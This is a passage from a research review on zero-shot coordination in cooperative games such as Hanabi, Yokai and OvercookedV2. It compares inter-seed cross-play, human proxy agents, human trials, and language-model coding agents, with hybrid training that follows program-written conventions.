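Repeating the varied-start experiment from Overcooked in Yokai would help to tell these apart. Researchers could save positions from cross-play games, let agents practise from them, and measure how much of the gap remains. They would have to save each player's history along with the cards, because a player's beliefs depend on earlier moves. The test would be fairer than the one in Overcooked if the positions came from agents that take no part in the final evaluation.

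The comparison between games also has gaps that would be easy to fill. None of these studies ran off-belief learning or high-entropy training in OvercookedV2, so Other-Play is the only Hanabi method with results in both new games. High-entropy training needs more seeds in Yokai to establish whether it is really worse than Other-Play there, and a second team should write its own version of off-belief learning. Chirra and colleagues report that programs written by language models reached much higher cross-play scores in both games, so the games themselves do not prevent better coordination.

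## Does success between AI agents predict success with people?

Most of the evidence so far, for and against Hanabi, comes from AI agents playing with other AI agents. A third view is that this reliance on AI partners is a bigger problem than the choice of game. Inter-seed cross-play measures whether agents agree with each other, and they can agree perfectly on conventions that people don't use.

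Suppose one training method always produces cars that keep left, while another produces cars that pick a side at random. The first method gets a perfect cross-play score because its cars never collide with one another, while the second method's cars collide in half of their encounters. But on French roads, where people keep right, the first method is more dangerous because all of its cars drive on the wrong side, compared with half of the second method's.

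The best evidence for this view comes from Hanabi itself, because researchers can change the partner while keeping the game and the agents the same. If the difficulty came only from the game, the methods that do best with one kind of partner should also do best with another.

### Programs that stand in for people

Trials with people are slow, expensive and hard to repeat. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Tin Dizdarević and colleagues therefore built human proxy agents from records of 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games on hanab.live, a website for playing Hanabi.

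The researchers began with behavioural cloning, training a neural network to predict a player's next action from everything that player had seen and done so far in the game. Such a clone plays sensibly while the game resembles the recorded games, but it has few examples to draw on after an unusual move. When playing with copies of themselves, the two-player clones scored zero in 11% and 18% of games, and the three-player clones in 76% and 66%.

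To make the clones sturdier, Dizdarević and colleagues continued training them by self-play, with a penalty for drifting away from human habits. Training minimized

$$(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{self-play}} + \lambda\, D_{KL}(\pi_{\text{clone}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{proxy}})$$

Here $L_{\text{self-play}}$ is the ordinary training loss, which falls as the agent plays better. $D_{KL}$ measures how far the proxy's action probabilities have moved from the clone's, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. Without the penalty, self-play from the same starting point produced agents that were weak, incompatible with human play, or both. With the penalty, the two-player proxies averaged 22.55 and 22.97 when playing with copies of themselves and scored zero in at most 0.1% of games.

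The two-player proxies still behaved much like the people in the records. In games held back from training, they predicted the exact human action 63% of the time, slightly less often than the clones had. The human action was among their four most likely choices 95% of the time. When a hint token was available, they gave hints on 45% and 48% of turns, compared with 47% for people. None of these checks involved a person playing with a proxy, which Dizdarević and colleagues call the ultimate validation.

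The proxies stay on a server so that researchers cannot tune agents to them. A research team registers its experiment in advance and gets a single run of 1,000 games. The team may also train on a small public sample of the human games, which includes 1,858 two-player games.

The first results seemed to support cross-play as a predictor of success with people. Ordinary self-play averaged 10.16 with the two-player proxies, Other-Play 13.91 and level-4 off-belief learning 21.04. Inter-seed cross-play would have predicted this order, and the order fits Hu and colleagues' hypothesis that progress in zero-shot coordination brings better coordination with people. Fictitious co-play, which trained one agent with 144 saved partners, averaged only 14.01.

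Off-belief learning also beat an agent trained to play with a clone built from the public sample of games. That agent averaged 19.41. When Dizdarević and colleagues built the clone from the full set of games, the average rose to 22.59, almost as high as the proxies' own. An agent can therefore learn to play with these partners from game records alone, if it has enough records.

### Where the ranking breaks down

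In November 2026, Chirra and colleagues published results for more recent methods, with four trained agents for each. They also used the Will-Hanabi bot, a program from the online Hanabi community that follows the first level of the H-group conventions:

| Training method | Inter-seed cross-play | With human proxies | With the H-group bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
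| High-entropy training | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Off-belief learning, level 6, reimplemented | 24.32 | 14.92 | 5.56 |

Of the four methods, high-entropy training has the best inter-seed cross-play score and the worst score with the proxies. The two scores rank only two of the six pairs of methods in the same order.

High-entropy training could have done worse than ordinary self-play by chance, because the self-play agents' average score with the proxies has a standard error of 1.54. But chance cannot explain the eight-point gap between high-entropy training and level-4 off-belief learning, since both of those averages have standard errors below 0.2.

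The standard errors also suggest what went wrong. Some self-play agents played much better with the proxies than others did, while the high-entropy agents all did about equally badly. The larger bonus for randomness apparently led every run to the same conventions, which differed from the proxies'. The theorem behind the method is about agreement between runs, so it gives no reason to expect that the runs will agree on a convention people use.

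The drop from level 4 to level 6 of off-belief learning is harder to interpret. The level-4 agents came from the original code and the level-6 agents from Forkel and colleagues' version, which uses a different learning algorithm. The extra levels, the new code or both could have caused the drop.

Inter-seed cross-play still helps rule out weak methods here, since ordinary self-play does poorly on all three tests. But the other three methods are within 0.7 points of one another in inter-seed cross-play and eight points apart with the proxies. Choosing among them by inter-seed score would mean picking the one that does worst with the proxies.

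No method scored well with the H-group bot, which averages 21.05 when paired with a copy of itself. A team that runs out of lives scores zero in these tests, so averages of 4 to 6 with the bot suggest that most games ended with the team losing all its lives. Unlike the language models in the next section, the agents had no chance to learn the bot's conventions. A person who had never read those conventions might also fail with this bot, so these scores are weak evidence about play with people in general.

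### Measuring what a hint conveys

A low score with human-like partners shows that something is wrong, but not which signals the agents missed. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, propose a more specific measure. For every card that a player plays, they calculate the chance of failure from the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. They then compare the average of these chances with how often the plays really failed:

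$$\text{convention gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat{p}_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i$$

$N$ is the number of plays, $\hat{p}_i$ is the calculated chance that play $i$ fails, and $y_i$ is 1 if it failed and 0 if it succeeded. A positive gap means players failed less often than expected from the literal information.

In one example, hints have told a player that a card is red or blue and that its rank is 2, 3, 4 or 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack has reached 3. The player can also see one copy each of the red 2, red 3, red 4 and blue 3 in the partner's hand and the discard pile. The player's other cards all arrived after the hints and carry no information. These possibilities remain:

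| Card | Copies left | Playable now |
|---|---|---|
| Red 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Red 3 | 1 | No |
| Red 4 | 1 | No |
| Red 5 | 1 | No |
| Blue 2 | 1 | No |
| Blue 3 | 0 | No |
| Blue 4 | 2 | Yes |
| Blue 5 | 1 | No |

Eight copies remain and three of them are playable, so the chance of failure is 5/8, or 62.5%. If people made 100 such plays and 10 failed, the gap between the expected and actual failure rates would be 52.5 percentage points.

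Fukushima and colleagues applied the measure to games between people on hanab.live, to a 2017 experiment in which 228 people played with AI partners, and to simulated games between rule-based programs. The gaps come from unrounded figures:

| Players | Plays | Predicted failures | Observed failures | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human pairs | 9,017 | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| People with AI partners | 15,472 | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 |
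| Simulated rule-based pairs | 62,479 | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |

On the same turns, the card with the lowest calculated risk would have failed 15.6% of the time, about three times as often as the card the human pairs played, so the pairs were not just picking the safest card.

When people played with AI partners, the gap between their predicted and actual failure rates depended on how the partner chose its hints. Two of the three programs in the 2017 experiment, Full and Intentional, chose each hint to prompt a particular next move by the person. The third, Outer, did not. The literal calculation predicted similar failure rates with all three, from 38% to 41%, but people actually failed in 14.4% of plays with Full, 17.6% with Intentional and 34.4% with Outer. Two people made more than half of all the human plays, but the difference doesn't depend on them, since all 22 people who played at least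 three games with both Full and Outer had a larger gap with Full.

#### What the gap proves

Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap is zero in the long run if three conditions hold: the shuffle is fair, the partner's choices reveal nothing beyond the literal content of the resulting hints and moves, and the player acts only on the record of the game. Every arrangement of the hidden cards that fits the record is then equally likely, so the calculated chance of failure is correct. If the long-run gap is not zero, at least one condition fails. If the shuffle is fair and nobody has outside information, the partner's choices must have carried extra meaning.

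A nonzero gap does not measure how much information passed between the players or prove that they shared a convention. A partner who just prefers to hint at playable cards will also create a positive gap. In one simulation, a program that played whatever card the last hint had touched had a gap of +15.5 points with such a partner. A gap near zero does not rule out extra meaning in the partner's hints, because positive and negative gaps can cancel and a player who takes no risks always has a gap of zero.

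For that reason, the −0.6 figure is weak evidence about AI agents in general. In the simulated games, the card was certain to succeed in 82% of plays. Learned agents can have large gaps. In self-play, the gap for off-belief agents rises from +1.6 points at level 1 to +21.7 at level 5, almost as high as for human pairs.

A larger gap does not mean better play either. Full's own plays had a gap of +16.9 points, but 15.4% of them failed. Intentional and Outer had gaps of zero on their own plays and almost never failed, because they played only cards they were sure of.

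#### Hints that point to another card

In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) broke the gap down by situation to find which signals people and off-belief agents share. The most common shared signal is a colour hint followed immediately by a play of the card it touched. The gap on these plays was +40.3 points for level-5 agents and +40.9 for people. Both treat a fresh colour hint as a sign that the card is playable. This shared habit may help explain why off-belief agents do comparatively well with the human proxies.

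People and agents differ most when a hint about one card leads a player to play another. Online players learn one such move, called the finesse. Suppose every stack has reached 1 and Ann tells Ben that an old card in his hand is a 3, which he can't play yet. If they have agreed on the finesse, Ben infers that he also has a 2 that Ann wants him to play, and he plays his newest card that hasn't received a hint.

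If hints are read literally, playing an untouched card right after a colour hint to a different card is reckless. People did this 193 times, and only 5.7% of the plays failed, although the calculated chance of failure was 69.6%. Plays that follow a colour hint to another card make up 2.6% of human plays and 0.3% of level-5 plays. The gap on these plays is +61.3 points for people and +13.7 for level-5 agents. Off-belief learning may be unable to discover the finesse, because each level starts from what the previous level's hints meant, and those hints were about the cards they touched.

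The finding also held in Dizdarević and colleagues' public sample of human games, which shares no games with the first set. But both sets come from the same website, so they are not independent samples of how people play.

Skill doesn't explain the difference, since level-5 agents average 24.16 points and the human games in the first set averaged 18.52. An agent can play Hanabi better than most people and still miss a signal that experienced players expect it to understand.

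### What people think of their AI partners

Few researchers have compared how well several AI partners play with real people. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) was the first study to compare a learned agent with a rule-based one in this way. The learned agent was the best Other-Play agent, which had averaged more than 22 points in cross-play, and the rule-based agent was SmartBot. Each of 29 people played three games with one agent and then three with the other, without knowing which was which. About half started with SmartBot.

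The scores did not differ significantly, though a trial this small could easily have missed a gap of a point or two. But people clearly preferred SmartBot, trusted it more, understood it better and thought it played better. Only one of the eight comparison questions, on mental workload, showed no preference. Some people found the Other-Play agent undemanding because they had given up on working with it. One complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away."

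The 19 people who rated themselves highly experienced gave the Other-Play agent much lower marks than the 10 novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. The three people who reached 24 points in a game with the Other-Play agent all still strongly preferred SmartBot. One of them had totalled 70 points over three games with the Other-Play agent and only 35 with SmartBot.

*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) later reported a much larger trial. The researchers first paired AI agents with one another for 125 games per pairing. Then 241 people each played four games with each of two agents, with the first game with each agent as practice. This part of the trial used eight agents, including one that moved at random. Afterwards, people answered questions about teamwork, trust and predictability, and the researchers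 combined the answers into a rating from 0 to 35.

The score a person and an agent achieved together only weakly predicted this rating. The correlation was 0.35, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and it fell to 0.20 without the random agent. Squaring these correlations shows that the score accounted for 12% of the variation in ratings with the random agent included and 4% without it.

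The trial gives little support for the idea that testing agents with a wider range of AI partners would remedy the weakness of inter-seed cross-play. Once Siu and colleagues left out the random agent, an agent's average score with unrelated AI agents had a correlation of only 0.05 with the human ratings, which is indistinguishable from zero. Other-Play had the best average with unrelated agents, at 16.4 points, but people rated it poorly. Off-belief agents averaged between 12.5 and 14.8 points and received some of the highest ratings.

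Inter-seed cross-play was a slightly better predictor, with a correlation of 0.23. But that figure comes from only five learned agents, three of which were levels of off-belief learning, so it may mostly reflect that people liked off-belief agents. Their popularity answers a question from 2021 by showing that people don't dislike learned agents as such.

People seemed to care a great deal about obvious mistakes. They could press a button to mark a partner's move as questionable. In 43% of the cases where they marked a card the agent had played, the agent should have known that the card could not be played. An agent that rarely makes such mistakes may earn more trust than one that scores a little higher, and researchers can count these mistakes without recruiting participants.

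Neither trial included human partners for comparison. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026), 94 students played two games each with another person, a rule-based agent and a learned agent. They rated each partner on two new questionnaires, one about how cooperative the partner seemed and one about the feeling of being a team. Scores on both questionnaires differed between better and worse partners. But the learned agent had trained only with the rule-based one, so its ratings don't show how people would rate agents built to work with strangers.

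How much people like a partner also differs from how well they play with it. The ratings are good evidence that score alone is an incomplete goal, but they don't show whether high-entropy agents would score badly with people. Neither of the trials by Siu and colleagues included such agents.

### How far proxies can replace people

The clearest evidence that inter-seed cross-play ranks methods wrongly comes from the proxies, so the third view depends heavily on how closely they resemble people. Fukushima and Puphal give a reason to doubt that resemblance. They trained a simple clone on 1,700 human games and checked it for the signals that people use. On one common play after a fresh colour hint, the clone had a gap of +59.9 points, so it had learned that signal well. For colour hints that point to another card, people have a gap of +61.3, but the clone's was −5.7, which is indistinguishable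 from zero. When the clone played its newest card without any hint on it, the play failed 95.5% of the time, so it had learned that people sometimes make this move but not when they make it.

The proxies may not have the same flaw. They learned from about sixty times as many two-player games and then trained further by self-play. Fukushima and Puphal found that clones of a level-5 agent copied its habits more faithfully as the number of training games grew from 1,858 to 20,000. Only Dizdarević's team can inspect the proxies, and it could run the same check on them. If the proxies lack the finesse, an agent that never uses it would score better with them than with the people they imitate.

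Another objection is that the players in the data are unusual. All the games used to build the proxies follow the H-group conventions, although players mix and adapt them. Pairs on the website who had rarely or never played together still had a gap of about +22 points, because they already knew the same conventions. A low score with the proxies may therefore show only that an agent hasn't learned one community's conventions. A beginner who takes hints literally might play well with a level-1 off-belief agent and badly with a proxy.

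This objection is partly right, but people in most settings share some conventions that an outsider has to learn, as drivers do. Pairing an agent with partners who follow a published system is a fair test of whether it can fit into an existing community, but a poor test of whether it can work with someone who knows only the rules.

The limited evidence from real people is more favorable to cross-play as a predictor. In Hu and colleagues' trial at a board game club, people averaged 15.8 points with an Other-Play agent and 9.2 with a self-play agent. Siu and colleagues' survey of earlier results lists the agents' cross-play scores as 22.5 and 21.1, so cross-play ranked them in the same order. But each person played only one game with each agent, and the trial used only two shuffles of the deck. It also took place before any method had nearly closed the gap in cross-play, which is when the proxies'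 ranking began to differ from the cross-play ranking.

None of this answers the critics' objections to Hanabi, because comparing partners within one game can show that a test is misleading but not that the game is representative of other work.

#### Partners who learn

A proxy also responds to its partner's earlier moves within a game, such as an unexpected hint, but it starts every game afresh, whereas a person remembers how a partner treated colour hints in previous games. Human players also agree on conventions beforehand and often discuss a game afterwards. Siu and colleagues therefore compare human play to few-shot coordination, in which partners get a few games to learn about each other.

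Nekoei and colleagues found in 2023 that zero-shot coordination algorithms struggle to adapt to new partners, and they urged researchers to study few-shot adaptation as well. The benchmark from Dizdarević and colleagues tests a limited form of few-shot adaptation, in which an agent can learn from the public games before it meets the proxies, but the proxies never learn about the agent. The sample games in the 2019 challenge served a similar purpose to these public games.

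An agent that scores badly with proxies might still do well with people, because people can adapt to it, especially if its conventions are consistent. High-entropy agents from different runs play almost alike, so someone who learned to work with one could probably work with all of them. The 2021 trial found only weak evidence of such learning. Scores rose significantly between the first set of three games and the second, but people changed partners between sets, so they may have been getting used to the game rather than to a partner. The improvement within each set, when people kept the same partner, narrowly missed statistical significance.

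### A trial that would settle the question

The most useful experiment would pair people with high-entropy agents and level-4 off-belief agents. The two methods are less than a point apart in inter-seed cross-play but eight points apart with the proxies, so the two tests predict very different gaps between them when they play with people. The trial should include experienced hanab.live players and newcomers who have learned only the rules, and no one should know which agent they are playing with. Pairs of human strangers playing the same deals would show what a good score is for each group.

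Such a trial would not need to be large. In the human-AI games that Fukushima and colleagues analysed, scores had a standard deviation of 8.5 points when teams that ran out of lives got zero. With that much variation, about 18 people per method, each playing one game, would give an 80% chance of detecting an eight-point difference. Detecting a four-point difference would take about 70 per method. The 2025 trial had roughly 60 people for each agent, so a similar trial with high-entropy agents added would be nearly large enough to detect the smaller difference. Each person should play several more games with the same agent, to show whether any difference shrinks as people adapt.

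If the two methods scored about the same with both groups, the proxies would be misleading and inter-seed cross-play would look like a much better test. If off-belief agents did better only with the hanab.live players, the proxies would mainly be measuring knowledge of one community's conventions. If they also did much better with newcomers, inter-seed cross-play would fail to identify good partners for people in general, even in the game researchers know best.

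## What language models change

People who need a shared convention usually talk about it first, which none of the agents described so far could do. Language models learn to predict text from a vast amount of human writing, which may already describe the convention, and a designer can also explain it to them in plain English. Partners who can agree on a convention don't have to guess it, so language might remove the problem that Hanabi poses. Or it might only change the problem, because somebody still has to choose the convention and both partners have to understand the words in the same way.

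### Putting Hanabi into words

Hu and Sadigh (2023), in *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, let a person choose the code by writing one instruction before training starts. They introduce the idea with a game called Say-Select, in which two players, Alice and Bob, have five balls in front of them. Some balls are worth +1 and the rest −1, and only Alice can see which are which. She says a number from 1 to 5, and Bob, who is blindfolded, either picks up a ball or ends the game. Any ball he picks up goes back on the table, now worth −1.

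Most people would expect Bob to pick up the ball Alice names and to quit when she repeats a number, since no ball is worth taking twice. Self-play training doesn't favor this code, because a team in which "2" means ball 5 can score just as well.

Hu and Sadigh give a language model the instruction, such as "Select the same number as Alice", along with a description of what Bob has observed. In Hanabi, they then ask the model whether the agent should take each possible action. An action gets a mark of 1 if the model leans towards yes and 0 if it leans towards no, and a formula turns the marks into probabilities, $p_{\text{LLM}}(a)$. During training, the agent usually takes the action with the highest value of

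$$Q(a) + \lambda \log p_{\text{LLM}}(a)$$

where $Q(a)$ is the score the team can expect after action $a$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the instruction. Every approved action gets the same fixed lead over every rejected one. If two codes earn equal scores, the lead decides between them. If a rejected action is worth much more, the agent takes it anyway. The language model therefore doesn't have to play well, which was important in 2023, when even the largest models could not play Hanabi at a human level.

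Different instructions produced agents that were equally strong at Hanabi but played differently. People scored significantly better with an agent when they knew its instruction, because that one sentence settled the choice of convention before the game began. But the method requires a description in words of every observation and action, which is easy to write for a colour hint and hard for the joint angles of a robot arm.

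In *A Generalist Hanabi Agent*, Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues (2025) used language only as a format for the game's state and actions, and supplied no instruction. Most Hanabi agents receive the state of the game as a string of ones and zeros and choose from a numbered list of actions. R3D2, the agent in the paper, reads a written list of the tokens, stacks, hands and hints, and its actions are phrases such as "reveal blue 2". Small pretrained language networks convert the situation and each action into lists of numbers, which the agent combines to estimate how good the action is.

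R3D2 learned through ordinary self-play, yet it scored about as well with R3D2 agents from other training runs as with its own copies. Sudhakar and colleagues suggest that two situations that differ only in colour look nearly identical as text, so the agent learns to treat them alike. A version that read text but chose from numbered actions did worse with agents from other runs, so describing the actions in words mattered too. But each method had only three training runs, and an agent that uses text could still develop a private convention about one colour.

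The format also let one agent play with two to five people, because an extra player only adds some text. GPT-4 played badly when the researchers prompted it to choose moves directly, scoring no more than 3 or 4 points.

### Training that stays close to human play

An older version of Hu and Sadigh's formula uses records of human games instead of a language model. Researchers have used it to build strong agents for both Hanabi and Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate alliances while competing for territory in Europe. These agents improve on human play while staying close to it.

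*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) introduced the method, called piKL, for chess, Go and Diplomacy, and put the Hanabi results in an appendix. The dates therefore don't support the idea that the method carried over from Hanabi to Diplomacy. The Diplomacy experiments used a version of the game without negotiation, so they did not test communication in words.

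PiKL chooses each action with a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{human}}(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

where $\pi_{\text{human}}(a)$ is how often people would take the action, according to a network trained on their games, and $Q(a)$ is the value that a search of future moves assigns to it. Suppose people choose A 90% of the time and B 10%, and the search finds that B is worth one point more. With $\lambda = 1$, the agent still picks A 77% of the time. With $\lambda = 0.25$, it picks B 86% of the time. In chess and Go, agents of this kind predicted human moves better than a pure imitator did and beat the imitator in more than 85% of games.

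Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, then used piKL to build a Hanabi partner. They cloned human players from game records and used piKL with several values of $\lambda$ to imitate players of different strengths. When playing with copies of themselves, the plain clone averaged 19.72 points and the piKL models averaged between 21.81 and 22.66. Next they trained an agent to play with these models. It chose actions by the same formula that Hu and Sadigh later used, but with probabilities from the clone instead of a language model. During games, the agent also searched ahead to avoid disastrous moves in unfamiliar situations.

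Hu and colleagues tested this agent with people of varied ability who had not practiced with it. The agent did better with them than human experts did with the same people. Siu and colleagues did not make this comparison in their trials.

Keeping close to human play has therefore worked in four very different games, although only Hanabi is fully cooperative. But the human habits came from records of each game, so only the method carries over to other tasks, and it needs similar records of human behavior. Where there are no such records, Hu and Sadigh's instruction can take their place.

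### How language models do in very small games

Language models have improved a lot since GPT-4 scored 3 points, so they might now coordinate well without special training. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two kinds of agent in nine small games, each built around a particular difficulty. A text agent reads a description of the situation and names its next action. A code agent reads the rules once and writes a program that can play either seat. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.2 wrote programs. The prompts explained cross-play and told the models to aim for a high score in it.

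One of the nine was the pet game, in the version where removing the barrier deducts 5 points and guarantees two strangers a total of 5. The programs averaged 9.75 with their own copies, 2.41 with programs from another run of the same model and −0.51 with programs from other models. Agents trained by ordinary self-play show the same pattern, but these agents had no self-play training and were clearly told to prepare for strangers.

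In their reasoning, some programs matched cat with "on" by listing the animals and the light's positions in what seemed the obvious order. Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, which matches cat with "off". Even a strict alphabetical rule would fail if one agent read the game in German, where *Hund* comes before *Katze*.

The text agents made similar mistakes. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro noted that neither code was inherently better, then used "on" for cat because it considered this the usual choice. Its partner, GPT-5.2, decided that "on" naturally meant dog. Some models, including Grok 4.1 Fast, switched the light on for both animals, so Bob could not tell from the light which animal it was. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, reliably removed the barrier.

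Hayler and colleagues also told the models that their partner was an identical copy. A model with a stable idea of the natural code could have used it to earn 10 every time. Instead, GPT-5.2 removed the barrier in only about 5% of trials, down from about 75%, and in the other trials it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw.

Words sometimes helped players coordinate. In a game with two equally good codes worth 10 and a safe option worth 8, programs from different models averaged 9.53 because they matched the labels in the same order. Other-Play and similar methods, which ignore labels, would choose the safe option and score 8. But words could also lead a model away from the best payoff. When one lever was worth slightly more than the rest and another had a big red arrow on it, Claude Opus 4.5 chose the lever with the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro chose the better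 lever.

The same kind of misunderstanding caused most failures in a small version of Hanabi with three colours and three ranks. For example, a player would assume that every card a hint pointed to was meant to be played, although the partner had not followed that rule.

#### A written rule against private codes

Hayler and colleagues propose that developers agree on a coordination-friendly definition, a short text that every agent receives. Their hand-written version tells an agent to reject any action that assumes an arbitrary convention, and to check for this by considering whether an equivalent signal could replace the chosen one or whether the players could swap roles. This resembles a verbal form of Other-Play's relabelling, except that the model has to recognize the symmetries itself.

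With this definition, four newer or similar models playing the pet game removed the barrier in every pairing and always scored 5. The average score for programs from different models rose from −0.51 to 4.46. However, the definition had little effect on the programs in most of the other games, and it could make agents too cautious. In a ten-round version of the pet game, strangers can work out a code in the early rounds and use it to score more later. GPT-5.2 averaged 82.71 in this version without the definition but 50 with it, because the model took the safe 5 points in every round.

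An automated search found a shorter definition, which tells agents to prefer actions that make sense under several plausible interpretations a partner might have. This definition improved Grok 4.1 Fast's results more than the hand-written one did, though the gains for other models were modest.

A definition of this kind doesn't specify a code for cat and dog, so developers could use the same text for many tasks. They would still have to agree on the text beforehand, as designers in Hu and colleagues' original problem have to agree on a training method.

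### Agents that write and test their own programs

Chirra and colleagues gave language models a much better chance to prepare. Their coding agents combine a model with the software that programmers normally use to run it, such as Codex or Claude Code. The agent receives the rules, a template and a tool for running games. It writes a program that can play every seat, observes games between copies of the program, and revises it for up to two hours. It has no access to the internet or the game's source code. The finished program then plays with partners from separate runs without further help from the model.

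Each model wrote six programs per game. The researchers worded the instructions differently for each run so that programs would not match just because the prompts were identical. They asked for a program that works with independently written partners and described self-play as a useful check on competence.

These are the results in OvercookedV2, the kitchen game with hidden recipes. Each cell for the two strongest models gives the self-play score, then the cross-play score:

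| Kitchen | Best earlier cross-play | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demo Cook Simple | 112 | 198 / 191 | 200 / 196 |
| Demo Cook Wide | 62 | 213 / 211 | 212 / 203 |
| Grounded Coordination Simple | 46 | 138 / 137 | 134 / 134 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | 83 | 152 / 150 | 158 / 130 |
| Test-time Simple | 7 | 161 / 155 | 174 / 172 |
| Test-time Wide | 23 | 214 / 177 | 231 / 218 |

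The earlier scores include results from two population-based methods that Chirra and colleagues ran themselves, one of which scored the 83. The other two models in the main comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, also beat every earlier method in all six kitchens. Programs written by different models also worked together, and pairings of GPT-6 Astra with Claude Fable 5.1 generally did best.

The Test-time kitchens are the most interesting because partners have to establish a signal during the game. When one of GPT-6 Astra's programs plays the cook who knows the recipe, it puts a marker on the counter and records which ingredient its partner then adds to the pot. If the choice was right, the program reuses that marker for that recipe. If the partner does nothing for a while, the program tries another marker, and if the partner starts reading a marker differently, the program discards what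 it has learned. When the program plays the other cook, it treats a changed marker as a sign that it has started the wrong soup.

During one run, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote several alternative partners to prepare its program for unfamiliar ones, and found that some could not read the program's two-marker signal. It then made the program switch signals whenever the pot stayed empty or the wrong ingredient went in. It also tested slow partners to make sure the program would not treat them as having misunderstood the signal. One of the invented partners still could not work with the final version.

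In Yokai, the card game about sorting hidden colours, the cross-play scores were:

| Version | Best earlier method | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine cards, with memory aid | 4.8 | 4.7 | 5.6 | 7.3 | 7.0 |
| Nine cards, no memory aid | 0.3 | 4.3 | 5.2 | 6.5 | 6.9 |
| Sixteen cards, with memory aid | 0.0 | 5.1 | 4.2 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

The small group of people who played the nine-card game without a memory aid averaged 5.7. In the sixteen-card game, one of GPT-6 Astra's programs treats a partner's moves as weak evidence about colours. If the partner puts two cards together after looking at both, the program treats a match as likely and plans accordingly. But it ends the game only when direct evidence proves that each colour is in a single group. This prevents it from wrongly ending the game early, which had been a common failure among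 the trained agents.

Weaker models did far worse. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.7, 0.3 and 0.0 in the three versions of Yokai, so good coordination in these games currently requires a very capable model.

### Hanabi with the conventions supplied

The ranking reversed in two-player Hanabi, where the best coding agents averaged 19.50 in inter-seed cross-play, about five points below high-entropy training. Chirra and colleagues suspect that it is hard to write code that tracks everything implied by a long series of hints and plays. A neural network can learn to do this over billions of turns. The critics' warning about relying on one game therefore applies here too, since a researcher who tested coding agents only in Hanabi would have ranked them below methods that the agents easily beat elsewhere.

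The programs looked much better with unfamiliar kinds of partner. Claude Fable 5.1's programs averaged 19.34 with the human proxies, about the same as level-4 off-belief agents. With the bot that follows the H-group conventions, they averaged 14.87, while off-belief agents averaged 5.19.

Chirra and colleagues then gave the models the written documentation for the first level of those conventions, including worked examples. The table shows the effect, with the last two rows covering a hybrid method described below.

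| Agent | Inter-seed cross-play | With human proxies | With the H-group bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, rules only | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, with conventions | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| GPT-6 Astra, rules only | 19.43 | 17.02 | 12.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra, with conventions | 21.11 | 17.87 | 19.98 |
| Hybrid, from Fable's programs | 23.98 | 20.98 | 21.69 |
| Hybrid, from Astra's programs | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

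Claude Fable 5.1's programs average 20.25 with the bot, which averages 21.05 with a copy of itself, so they follow its conventions nearly as well as it does. This came from reading the documentation, and no amount of self-play had achieved it. In three-player games, the programs also learned the finesse from the documentation. In this move, a hint about one card signals a player to play another. GPT-6 Astra's programs completed none of the available finesses without the documentation and 32% with it, compared with 48% for the bot.

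The documentation helped much less with the human proxies. Claude Fable 5.1's average with them fell by about a point, though chance could explain the drop. The people behind the proxies mix and adapt the H-group conventions, so a program that sticks to the first level may misread them. Weaker models had trouble turning the documentation into code. Claude Sonnet 5's average with the bot rose from 6.02 to 12.79, but its inter-seed score fell from 15.60 to 10.49. GPT-5.6 Luna did worse on every test, with its inter-seed score falling from 13.19 to 0.93.

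#### Combining a program with a trained network

The hybrid method uses a program as a guide for training a neural network. The network practises by self-play with a large bonus for randomness, as in high-entropy training, but training now minimizes

$$L_{\text{self-play}} - 0.2\;\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi(a_{\text{program}})\right]$$

Here $L_{\text{self-play}}$ is the ordinary training loss and $\pi(a_{\text{program}})$ is the probability that the network gives to the action the program would take. The second term is large when this probability is low, so the network learns to play well while mostly following the program's conventions. piKL and Hu and Sadigh use the same approach, with human records and a language model's answers, respectively, in place of the program. Using a program also takes less compute than querying a language model about each action, because the language model is only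 needed before training begins.

The hybrid agents scored slightly higher with the H-group bot than the bot does with itself, presumably because they follow its conventions and choose their moves more skilfully. With the proxies, the better group of hybrid agents averaged 21.75, against 19.70 for level-4 off-belief agents in the same tests. The real lead may be a little smaller, because Dizdarević and colleagues had measured 21.04 for off-belief learning. An agent that learned from the full set of human games reached 22.59, so the better hybrid group came within 0.84 points of it without seeing any of those games.

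The clearest evidence in Hanabi that agents lacked conventions comes from comparing the hybrid with plain high-entropy training. High-entropy agents score 24.48 with their own copies and the Astra hybrid scores 24.28, so the two are almost equally skilled. With the proxies, high-entropy agents average only 11.64. Training the hybrid with a small push towards a program that had the conventions in writing raised the average with the proxies by ten points.

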